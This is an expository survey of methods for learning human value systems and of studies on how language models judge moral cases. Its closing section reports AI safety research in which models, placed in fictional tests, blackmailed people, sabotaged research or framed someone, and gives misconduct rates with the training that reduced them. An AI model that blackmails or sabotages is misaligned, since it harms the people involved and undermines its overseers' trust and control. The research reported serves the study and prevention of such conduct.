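Weighting the totals gives the same result as adding up the weighted rewards, since 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. The weights can therefore turn the vector into a single reward for each step, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy that maximises it. The drawback is that ten small intrusions of −0.1 count as much as one large intrusion of −1.

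The framework also assumes that everyone in the society understands each value in roughly the same way, and that agents choose based on their values and consider other factors only to break ties.

### From comparisons to rewards

To learn a grounding, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use *preference-based reinforcement learning*, which fits rewards to comparisons between trajectories. For each value, an expert compares pairs of trajectories and gives a number y between 0 and 1. A y near 1 means that the first trajectory is much better aligned with the value, and 0.5 means that the two are equal. In terms of the alignments A and A′ of the two trajectories, the number should be:

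y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′))

If the alignments are 2 and 1, y is about 0.73. A neural network proposes rewards, which give a predicted answer p by the same formula. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all N comparisons:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a comparison with y = 0.73, the loss is 0.69 if the network predicts 0.5, 0.58 if it predicts 0.73, and 0.85 if it predicts 0.95. The loss is therefore lowest when the prediction matches the size of the difference as well as its direction.

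The size of a difference in alignment matters because the weights determine how much of one value makes up for less of another. If the answer is only "the first is better", y = 1, and the loss keeps falling as the network exaggerates the difference. Exact answers prevent this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories and training reaches the minimum loss, the learned alignments of those trajectories all differ from the true ones by the same constant. This doesn't change which trajectory an agent prefers.

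Few people could say that one evening was better for privacy by exactly 0.73. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings instead and using them in the formula in place of the alignments. The result then depends on the rating scale. Ratings of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale give y = 0.88 for the better trajectory, while the equivalent ratings of 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale give 0.98. If residents rated privacy out of ten and safety out of five, the learned differences in privacy could be twice as large as they should be, and the same weights would lead to different choices.

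### Inferring weights from behaviour

Experts' comparisons can establish what the values mean, but not how much a particular agent cares about each one. To learn this, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method assumes that an agent's observed trajectories, or *demonstrations*, are the best available under some unknown reward function, and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

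Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Suppose a nurse always knocks rather than entering silently or walking away. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for these three actions explain the nurse's behaviour, and so do rewards of 10, 0 and 9. If the resident can't hear a knock, entering is the best action under the first set and leaving is the best under the second. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they don't learn groundings from good behaviour alone. Comparisons, by contrast, can include two poor options, such as entering silently and walking away.

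Once the value rewards are fixed, inverse reinforcement learning only has to find one weight per value. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Combine the value rewards into one reward, using the current weights.
2. Compute a policy for that reward. The policy makes better actions more likely but never rules any out.
3. Compare how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each state.
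4. Adjust the weights to reduce the differences.

For instance, if the policy evacuates a burning building less often than the observed firefighter does, the algorithm shifts weight towards the values that reward evacuation. It ends with a set of weights and a policy that imitates the agent.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a high-rise building chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Each of the 1,200 states records details such as the intensity of the fire and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives even at great risk. In Roadworld, an agent drives through a network of 714 road segments, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

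For each value, the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. They computed the answers from the true rewards, so there were no human errors or disagreements. When tested on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories under various weights, the learned groundings ranked 100% of pairs correctly in Roadworld and between 98.7% and 99.5% in Firefighters. Roadworld was easier because each value depended on a single feature, such as fuel use, whereas the rewards in Firefighters followed rules with several conditions.

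In Firefighters, the inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. In Roadworld, the learned policies chose the same routes as the original agents, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
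| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the method gives it a weight of 0.148. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can produce the same routes. The error would matter if the driver bought an electric car and energy use no longer followed travel time. A planner with the learned weights might then choose a slower route to save energy, which this driver would not want. It would also be false to tell the driver that sustainability had influenced the choice.

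These results show that the method can recover values under favourable conditions. The only baseline for inferring weights was the same algorithm given the true groundings, so the experiments don't show whether another learning method would do better. The researchers also used each agent's policy to calculate how often it took each action, whereas a real application would have to estimate this from a limited number of demonstrations. If an expert took 30 seconds per comparison, 10,000 comparisons would take 83 hours for each value.

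### Train travellers with different priorities

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) learned one shared grounding and several sets of weights, one for each *cluster* of people with similar preferences. Their data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains.

The travellers' choices were real, but the researchers generated the comparisons for single values with their own rules. A faster route was better for time efficiency, and a cheaper one was better for cost efficiency. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, the rules did not constrain how the network ranked comfort.

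With a single set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model used the freedom it had in those 28% of cases. The network that scored comfort also received the time and cost of each route, so its "comfort" score may partly measure whatever made people choose a route.

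With three clusters, the match rose to 84.5%:

| Cluster | Average size | Largest weight | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | Comfort, 0.92 | Fewer business trips than average |
| 2 | 88 | Time efficiency, 0.70 | 23% on business, compared with 9% overall |
| 3 | 38 | Cost efficiency, 0.89 | 16% shopping, compared with 8% overall |

The model had no information about the purpose of the trips, so these patterns are some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences. But the clusters may reflect circumstances more than values. For example, someone who pays for speed on a business trip might choose the cheapest train on a shopping trip.

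Keeping the values separate made the model less accurate. A network that learned one overall reward, with no named values, matched 96.4% of the choices. Some of this advantage may be overfitting, since the travellers all compared different trips and a flexible model can more easily fit each choice separately. But when the researchers relaxed the priority on getting each value right, the model with a single set of weights also improved, from matching 80.7% of the choices to 89.5%. Its component for time efficiency then agreed with the definition of that value only 64% of the time. A model can therefore predict choices better when its components are allowed to depart from the values they are named after.

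### Learning a society's values and policies together

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to sequences of decisions. Each person compares pairs of trajectories by each value and then overall, saying only which is better or that they are equal. Three measures assess the result:

- *Coherence* is how often the shared grounding agrees with people's comparisons by single values. If it disagrees with one resident on 10% of pairs and with another on 20%, the coherence is 85%.
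- *Representativeness* is how often the weights of each person's cluster agree with that person's overall comparisons.
- *Conciseness* is the share of pairs that the two most similar clusters rank differently. A low figure suggests that some clusters are redundant.

Giving everyone their own cluster would make representativeness high, but conciseness would be close to zero if any two people had similar preferences. The method first makes coherence as high as possible, then balances the other two measures.

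The algorithm, SVSL-P, starts with a fixed set of comparisons. It assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their answers, updates the rewards and weights, and reassigns people as the clusters change. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so one network can act for every cluster. It regularly asks people to compare trajectories from this policy and uses their answers to correct the rewards.

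The researchers tested SVSL-P only on simulated agents. They used 15 firefighters with five value systems, in a version of Firefighters with five actions and 400 states. They also used 28 agents with 14 value systems in a driving simulation, where the values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. They compared SVSL-P with SVSL, which learns only from the fixed comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing method that asks for new comparisons but doesn't form clusters as it learns. Afterwards, the researchers grouped PbMORL's agents themselves. The figures are averages over ten runs:

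| Simulation and method | Clusters | Coherence | Represent­ativeness | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 2 | 85.9% | 91.5% | 16.3% | 46.7 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2–4 | 89.2% | 92.2% | 6.7% | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4–5 | 95.9% | 96.8% | 4.9% | 0.17 |
| Driving, SVSL | 1–5 | 69.5% | 77.1% | 5.1% | 18.6 |
| Driving, PbMORL | 5–9 | 76.1% | 89.0% | 3.1% | 1.78 |
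| Driving, SVSL-P | 4–6 | 83.9% | 90.8% | 4.4% | 1.52 |

The last column measures the quality of the policies as the most that an agent with any weights could lose if it had to choose from the clusters' learned policies instead of the best known ones. SVSL-P did best on this measure in both simulations, although its results varied considerably between runs. In Firefighters, only 47% of its clusters had a policy that was among the best possible, but the rest were close.

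SVSL-P also uses more realistic queries than PbMORL. PbMORL can query the preferences of an agent with any combination of weights, even if no such agent exists, whereas SVSL-P queries each agent only about its own preferences and its understanding of the values.

### Accurate predictions, useless policies

In Firefighters, SVSL correctly predicted 91.5% of overall preferences in comparisons it had not seen, and PbMORL predicted 92.2%. But SVSL's policies performed very poorly, with a maximum loss of 46.7 in a simulation where the best policies score only about 4 to 8 on each value. The researchers conclude that SVSL's rewards failed to generalise.

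A reward can predict comparisons well and still produce a bad policy, because policy training searches for high rewards. If the network overestimates the reward for an unusual action, the error hardly affects its accuracy on ordinary trajectories, but training will lead the policy to repeat that action. SVSL never received feedback on the trajectories that its own rewards encouraged, so these errors were not corrected.

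The original Firefighters experiment also used fixed comparisons, and its policies worked, which may be due to differences in the data. That experiment had 10,000 exact comparisons per value, of trajectories in which most actions were random. SVSL had 1,500 simple ones, mostly of trajectories by competent agents, so its data contained fewer examples of bad behaviour. SVSL-P's advantage over SVSL may also come partly from having more answers, and partly from querying the right trajectories.

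### A choice that no weights can explain

All the simulated agents in these experiments chose by weighted sums, so the experiments couldn't test whether people do. Suppose the robot has three options at the bathroom door:

| Option | Safety | Privacy | Score if safety has weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter with cameras on | 1 | 0 | w |
| Stay outside | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Open the door slightly and call out | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

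The two weights add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. One of the first two options therefore always scores at least 0.5, and the third never wins. But a resident who used a threshold filter to require at least 0.3 on both values would accept only the third option.

No weights can represent this resident's preferences. The third option ranks above entering only if w is below 0.4, and above staying outside only if w is above 0.6. A learning algorithm would get at least one of these comparisons wrong, however much data it had.

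Entering on half of all occasions and staying outside on the other half would leave the resident with no privacy on some occasions and no help on others. A defender of weighted sums could point out that this policy would still average 0.5 on both values, which is better than 0.4. But averaging makes less sense for being found after a fall than for a value like fuel economy, where a good day can make up for a bad one.

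The algorithm could also avoid the problem by changing the grounding. If people say only which option is better for each value, the third option could just as well have alignments of 0.6 and 0.6, since it would still come between the other two on both. Equal weights would then select it. In an appendix to their 2025 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a related example, in which a person prefers the first of three options to the second and the second to the third:

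| Grounding | First option | Second option | Third option | Can any weights explain the preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | Yes, such as 0.6 and 0.4 |
| G₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | No |

Both groundings rank the options identically on each value. Under G₂, preferring the first option to the second requires the first weight to be larger, while preferring the second to the third requires the second weight to be larger, so no weights fit both preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the grounding and the weights have to be learned together. This improves the fit, but the learned meaning of privacy then depends partly on what lets a weighted sum match the preferences. Exact comparisons would fix the distances between options and rule out such adjustments, leaving the resident's choice unexplained.

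Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can't represent some value systems. They could replace the weights with another neural network, but that would make the value system hard to interpret. They prefer to look into weights that change with context, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. Context-dependent weights would help with some preferences, but not with the resident's, because the third option loses under every set of weights.

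### What people can still read

A learned model of this kind keeps some symbolic parts. People name the values, and each value has its own component in the reward vector. The weights are readable, so a care home could see that one cluster of residents gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 0.2. The robot could explain that it stayed outside because the loss of privacy outweighed the gain in safety.

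It might not be able to explain why entering counted as a large loss of privacy. Whether it can depends on the form of the reward. In Roadworld, each value's reward is a weighted sum of fuel use, discomfort and travel time, so anyone can check that sustainability depends on fuel. In Firefighters, the reward for each value comes from a neural network with three hidden layers, which approximates hand-written rewards that fit in a table with twelve rows. The connections between those layers alone have 10,000 weights, and none of them corresponds to a condition such as "the fire is severe and the equipment isn't ready".

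People can still test a neural network by giving it cases and looking at the scores. For example, they can compare two states that differ only in whether the equipment is ready, to see how much readiness matters in that situation. But readiness might matter differently when the fire is more intense, and nobody can check every combination in a large model. With an explicit rule, a reader can see every case it covers by reading it.

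A shared learned grounding also hides how people differ over what a value means. Suppose half the residents think that a nurse's visit is worse for privacy than a camera, and the other half think the opposite. A shared grounding must rank one option as worse or rank them equally, so its coherence on this comparison can't exceed 50%. Readers could tell from the low figure that residents disagree, but not what each group means by privacy. Learning separate groundings for different agents remains future work.

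### Wrong rules and wrong rewards

*Misspecification* means that a formal definition of a value differs from what people intended. Learning is supposed to reduce it, but the Firefighters simulation itself seems to contain an example. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. Their formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is:

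1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge

Knowledge is 0 when it is poor and 1 when it is good, so the formula gives firefighters a lower score for knowing more. At a fire intensity of 3, evacuating scores 0.4 with poor knowledge and 0.3 with good knowledge. Anyone who reads the formula can notice this and change the sign. A network trained on comparisons from the formula would learn the same mistake, and the accuracy test would mark the mistake as correct because it measures agreement with the formula.

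The robot can also learn the wrong definition from real data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn of biased samples and accidental correlations. For instance, if the residents who value privacy most refuse to take part in the study, the robot will learn a definition from people who care less about it. Correcting this would require finding the fault in the data, collecting better comparisons and retraining the network, whereas a rule may need only a one-line change.

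A *misgeneralised* reward is harder to detect because it fits the data people provided but goes wrong elsewhere. In Firefighters, SVSL's rewards predicted most overall preferences correctly but produced useless policies. Rules can also fail in new situations, but if no rule applies, the AATS marks the transition as neutral, and a designer can list the cases the rules don't cover. A neural network scores every case without showing which scores are based on evidence.

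A learned reward, however, can give sensible answers in cases that no rule covers but that resemble its data. It can also combine many weak considerations that nobody could put into a formula, which may be what the doctors needed for justice. Learning is therefore most attractive where people can recognise a value but can't define it, provided they can also judge the situations the policy will lead to.

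Like rules, learned rewards depend on features that a designer has chosen. If those features don't record consent, no number of comparisons will teach the robot to ask for it. Adding the feature is a practical problem in the care home, because people would need detailed records of what happened in the bathroom to compare evenings by how well they respected privacy.

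## Alignment judgements made by language models

A language model can judge a case without features chosen in advance. To find out whether opening the bathroom door respects privacy, a designer can describe the situation in a paragraph, name the value and ask the model. The designer does not have to define states, write rules or collect comparisons for this household.

The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each one it calculates how probable every possible token is. Its judgement about the door therefore depends on which words its training has made probable after a description like this one.

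### Where the judgement comes from

Most of a model's moral vocabulary comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked a small model, OLMo-2 1B, through this process. After 1,000 training steps, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed", from sentences with a neutral one, such as "greeted". When the moral meaning depended on several words together, this took about 5,000 steps, and the classifier was less accurate (77% compared with 96%).

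*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 larger models. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it read short descriptions of wrongs, sorted into five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). To find a direction for each concern, they took the average activity for its descriptions and subtracted the average for the others. When a model read Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern, its activity tended to lie further along that concern's direction. Pushing the activity along a direction shifted the model's moral answers. Pretraining alone produced this structure, and later training changed parts of it.

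In later training, people often compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The comparisons usually produce one overall reward, not a separate reward for each value as in the firefighter simulation. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons by consulting written principles.

Developers can also train a model on the principles themselves. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and says that it directly shapes the models' behaviour, but that this behaviour may fall short of it. An earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the current one relies more on judgement in each situation, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026).

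Finally, a user can put a value's name or definition in the prompt. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) ask a model whether advice in a given situation should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. These answers resemble the three marks in the AATS, but the model supplies them itself.

An early system, Delphi, learned from a large collection of crowd-sourced moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more robust to small changes of context than the models in an earlier study. Critics objected that its data came from a narrow range of people, and that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement when it only represented the judgements in its data.

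### One case in, one judgement out

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested how language models judge excuses. In one case, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no, because the car is stolen. The models had to say whether the excuse was reasonable and choose which of four reasons best explained their answer. Every model rejected the excuse and gave "morally wrong" as the main reason.

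Reaching a verdict by hand would take much more preparation:

| What the judgement needs | Written by hand | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Propositions such as "car stolen", "at toll booth" and "toll paid" | Two sentences of ordinary English |
| The action | An operator for driving on without paying | Nothing further |
| The standard | A rule for which excuses cancel the duty to pay | Instructions and a list of possible answers |
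| The result | A mark that a reader can trace to a rule | An answer and a stated reason |

The language model can use the same instructions to judge a new case, such as one about someone who won't walk the dog today because they walked it yesterday. Someone would have to add dogs and walks to the hand-written model before it could judge that case. In the care home, the language model could take account of a towel under the door or a visitor in the hall if the description mentions them, even if no one had written a proposition for either.

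### Whether models notice what matters

This coverage is useful only if the model identifies the right considerations, and the evidence that it can is better than some critics have suggested. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice above that of professional ethicists, although people can rate advice highly even when it is wrong.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend the models against a more demanding test called MoReBench. In that test, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and another model checked whether an answer met them. Leading models typically scored only 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers listed considerations while the models wrote essays, and a good essay need not mention everything relevant. They therefore asked models to write criteria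 too, for 100 of the dilemmas:

| Model | Philosophers' considerations in the model's criteria | Score for the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 11 models produced 5,748 criteria with no human counterpart, while 2,542 human criteria had no counterpart in a model's list. Of the models' extra criteria, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma. The two sides had similar numbers of unmatched criteria about consequences, harm and benefit (878 and 917).

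These results show that models can identify many of the considerations philosophers identify, but they are weaker evidence of how well models weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, came within eight points of the best model at listing considerations, but its essay scored far lower. A robot at the bathroom door needs to weigh safety, privacy and dignity as well as list them.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% that broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should suit most good answers. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but the new ones may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956.

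Models' moral judgements also depend on how a dilemma is written. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with people on standard moral dilemmas, which often point out the morally relevant facts, and on new ones designed to test whether the reader notices those facts. As Zhu and Lazar summarise it, models did as well as people or better under favourable conditions, but had trouble finding the relevant facts among irrelevant detail. A robot's record of an evening consists mostly of such detail.

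### The same verdict for different reasons

The toll-booth case comes from a test of whether models that agree with people also give the same reasons. Machidon and colleagues chose 500 short cases from an existing benchmark, 100 in each of five areas: everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people and seven models judged each case under the same instructions.

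The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched those of the majority of the human judges 88% to 89% of the time. Gemma 27B, the best of the four open models, did so 86% of the time. The human judges agreed with one another 88% of the time.

For everyday morality and for excuses, people and models could choose several of ten principles as their reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. If a person cites harm and promise-keeping and a model cites harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. The averages were:

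| Area | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

People agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with models, and the middle column includes the weaker open models. The apparently low average overlap between people and models is therefore weak evidence that they reason differently.

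The reasons given are stronger evidence. When people judged excuses, their most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty (38%), while the leading models' was that something was morally wrong (57%). In the toll booth case, two of the three people said that stealing the car had nothing to do with paying the toll, whereas the models' answers were that the theft was wrong. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did, although it was the principle people cited most in this area.

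A difference in reasons matters when the facts change. If the driver had borrowed the car, a judge who found the excuse irrelevant would still reject it, but one who objected only to the theft might not. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so nobody can be sure that the verdict would change with the facts. Machidon and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal reasoning. They also had only five judges, who shared a broadly Central European background.

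### Verdicts that change with the wording

A symbolic system always gives the same verdict for the same state, but a language model may change its verdict when only the wording of the situation changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested this by looking at what models did in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored a chemical leak and had to decide whether to intervene before it had legal approval. Each job came in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of seriousness. The researchers ran each combination 100 times on each of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

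Rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action by as much as 99 percentage points. The largest gap was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models. These are each model's worst results from three scripted jobs, so they don't show how often such gaps occur. But a care home that tested its robot with one wording could badly misjudge what the robot would do with another.

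Models did respond to changes that mattered. In another job, where they could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% when it was half the customer's pension.

But a model can be consistent and still choose wrongly. In the third job, a customer asked a financial company about its use of data, and the same model always disclosed the details. It often still disclosed them in a version where the company said its internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. When the right choice was clear, the model made it only a little over 70% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar problem after training a model to argue better about moral questions, with the model judging its own arguments. Changes in how a dilemma was presented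 reversed the model's verdict half as often as before, but its accuracy on other moral tests fell.

Writing the situation in propositions removes this sensitivity to wording, although two people could still encode the same account differently.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

Rakshit and colleagues looked for gaps between language models' stated values and their advice in 4,941 situations in which someone wanted advice. For example, suppose a resident asks whether to accept a camera in the bedroom. A model might first state that its advice should encourage both self-direction and security, then recommend the camera without mentioning self-direction.

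Each model first stated its position on Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote its advice in two ways, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The alignment score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the advice matches the stated values more closely. On a sample of 500 situations, the scores were:

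| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Three of the four models scored lower when they reasoned before answering. When GPT-4o reasoned about achievement, power or stimulation, it often left those values out of its final advice. It kept security and universalism more often.

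Some of the gap may be harmless. The score treats a value that the advice omits as neutral, so omitting an endorsed value counts as a mismatch, even though good advice to a worried resident would probably omit most of the ten. The gaps also appear modest on a second measure. GPT-4o's average distance of 0.17 is equivalent to three or four of the ten values each being one step off, such as from "encourage" to "neutral".

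Checking the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues built a system that compares the advice with the model's stated values and rewrites the advice where the two differ. Two rounds of this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.58, while correcting only the reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. The system found mismatches with the same method the researchers used to score the results, which favours the system. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

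The "actions" in this study are written advice, so the results don't show whether a robot that claimed to value privacy would respect it in its physical actions.

### When training one value moves others

In a symbolic model, a designer can change the rule for privacy without changing the rules for safety. Training a language model to judge privacy differently may also change how it judges safety, because the same network produces its judgements about every value. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measures these side effects.

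The researchers use 29,568 items, each describing a social situation and an action that expresses or suppresses a value. A model rates each action from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert its ratings into a score from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They then try to strengthen or weaken one value and collect the ratings again. If the target value's score moves by 0.12 in the intended direction and another value's score falls by 0.06, the second score has moved half as far.

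Chen and Shen also correlate the changes in each pair of values across the items, and combine these correlations into one figure, the *tax*. A high tax means that values tend to change together, but the other values haven't necessarily got worse, since the measure counts welcome changes too.

They tried steering four models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B, by putting examples in the prompt. This sometimes backfired. Attempts to weaken stimulation in GPT-4o-mini moved it in the wrong direction, by 0.11 to 0.18. Only Qwen3-4B received further training, to weaken its preference for power. Some of it used examples of good answers, and some used pairs of better and worse answers:

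| Training of Qwen3-4B | Step | Change in the target value | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| Pairs of answers | 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| Pairs of answers | 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Good examples | 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 |

The second and third rows have almost the same effect on power but different taxes, so a developer who checked only the target would miss the difference. Chen and Shen also write that good examples achieved the larger change with a modest tax, but in their own figures the best change from good examples was 0.029, compared with 0.125 from pairs.

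It is hard to tell how large these taxes are because the printed formula includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, which would make every tax at least 1. If Chen and Shen left out these self-correlations, a tax of 0.12 would mean a typical correlation of only 0.04 between different values. That is weak, although some pairs could be much more strongly correlated. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, often had the highest taxes.

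The study concerns models' ratings of actions, not their behaviour. A care home that trained its robot to give more weight to security would still have reason to retest the robot's judgements about every other value.

### Learning a value or a coincidence

A model may also have to infer someone's values from a few of their choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn that the patient values being informed, or that the patient likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn the underlying value or the surface preference in such cases.

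In each trial, the model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by the same user. The user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict a choice in which the styles had changed places:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (always chosen) | Promotes justice, informal |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal | Promotes justice, formal |

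In the test, the first option matches the value and the second matches the style. Across nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, the predictions matched the value only 30% of the time. More examples made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25%, and telling models to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

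The examples fit both explanations equally well, so predicting the formal option isn't a mistake in logic. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to predict the option that fits the value. In one of their checks, they told people what the user valued, and those people predicted the option that fitted the value 91% of the time. Nobody measured how well people predict from the examples alone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure may not hold for current ones.

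The low rate with explicit instructions is more worrying, because those instructions remove the doubt about what the researchers want. Models did well when told which values the options represented, which suggests that they have trouble inferring values from the choices. Learning separate rewards has a similar weakness, since the method wrongly credited the driver with caring about sustainability. Naming the value in a rule avoids this problem but requires someone to know which value to name.

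This test concerns predictions about a user's choice. It doesn't measure the models' own values or how they behave.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need training that carries over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's research on this problem, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller Haiku-class models. The researchers measured behaviour in fictional situations that gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

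They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations built like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better:

| Training data | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
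| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that the training carried over. In the training examples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misconduct. Claude drafted each answer in the examples, then revised it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so the training helped only when the advice was good.

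Training on situations like the tests lowered the rate of misconduct on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A low score after this kind of training therefore may not mean that the problem is fixed.

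Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a Haiku-class model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

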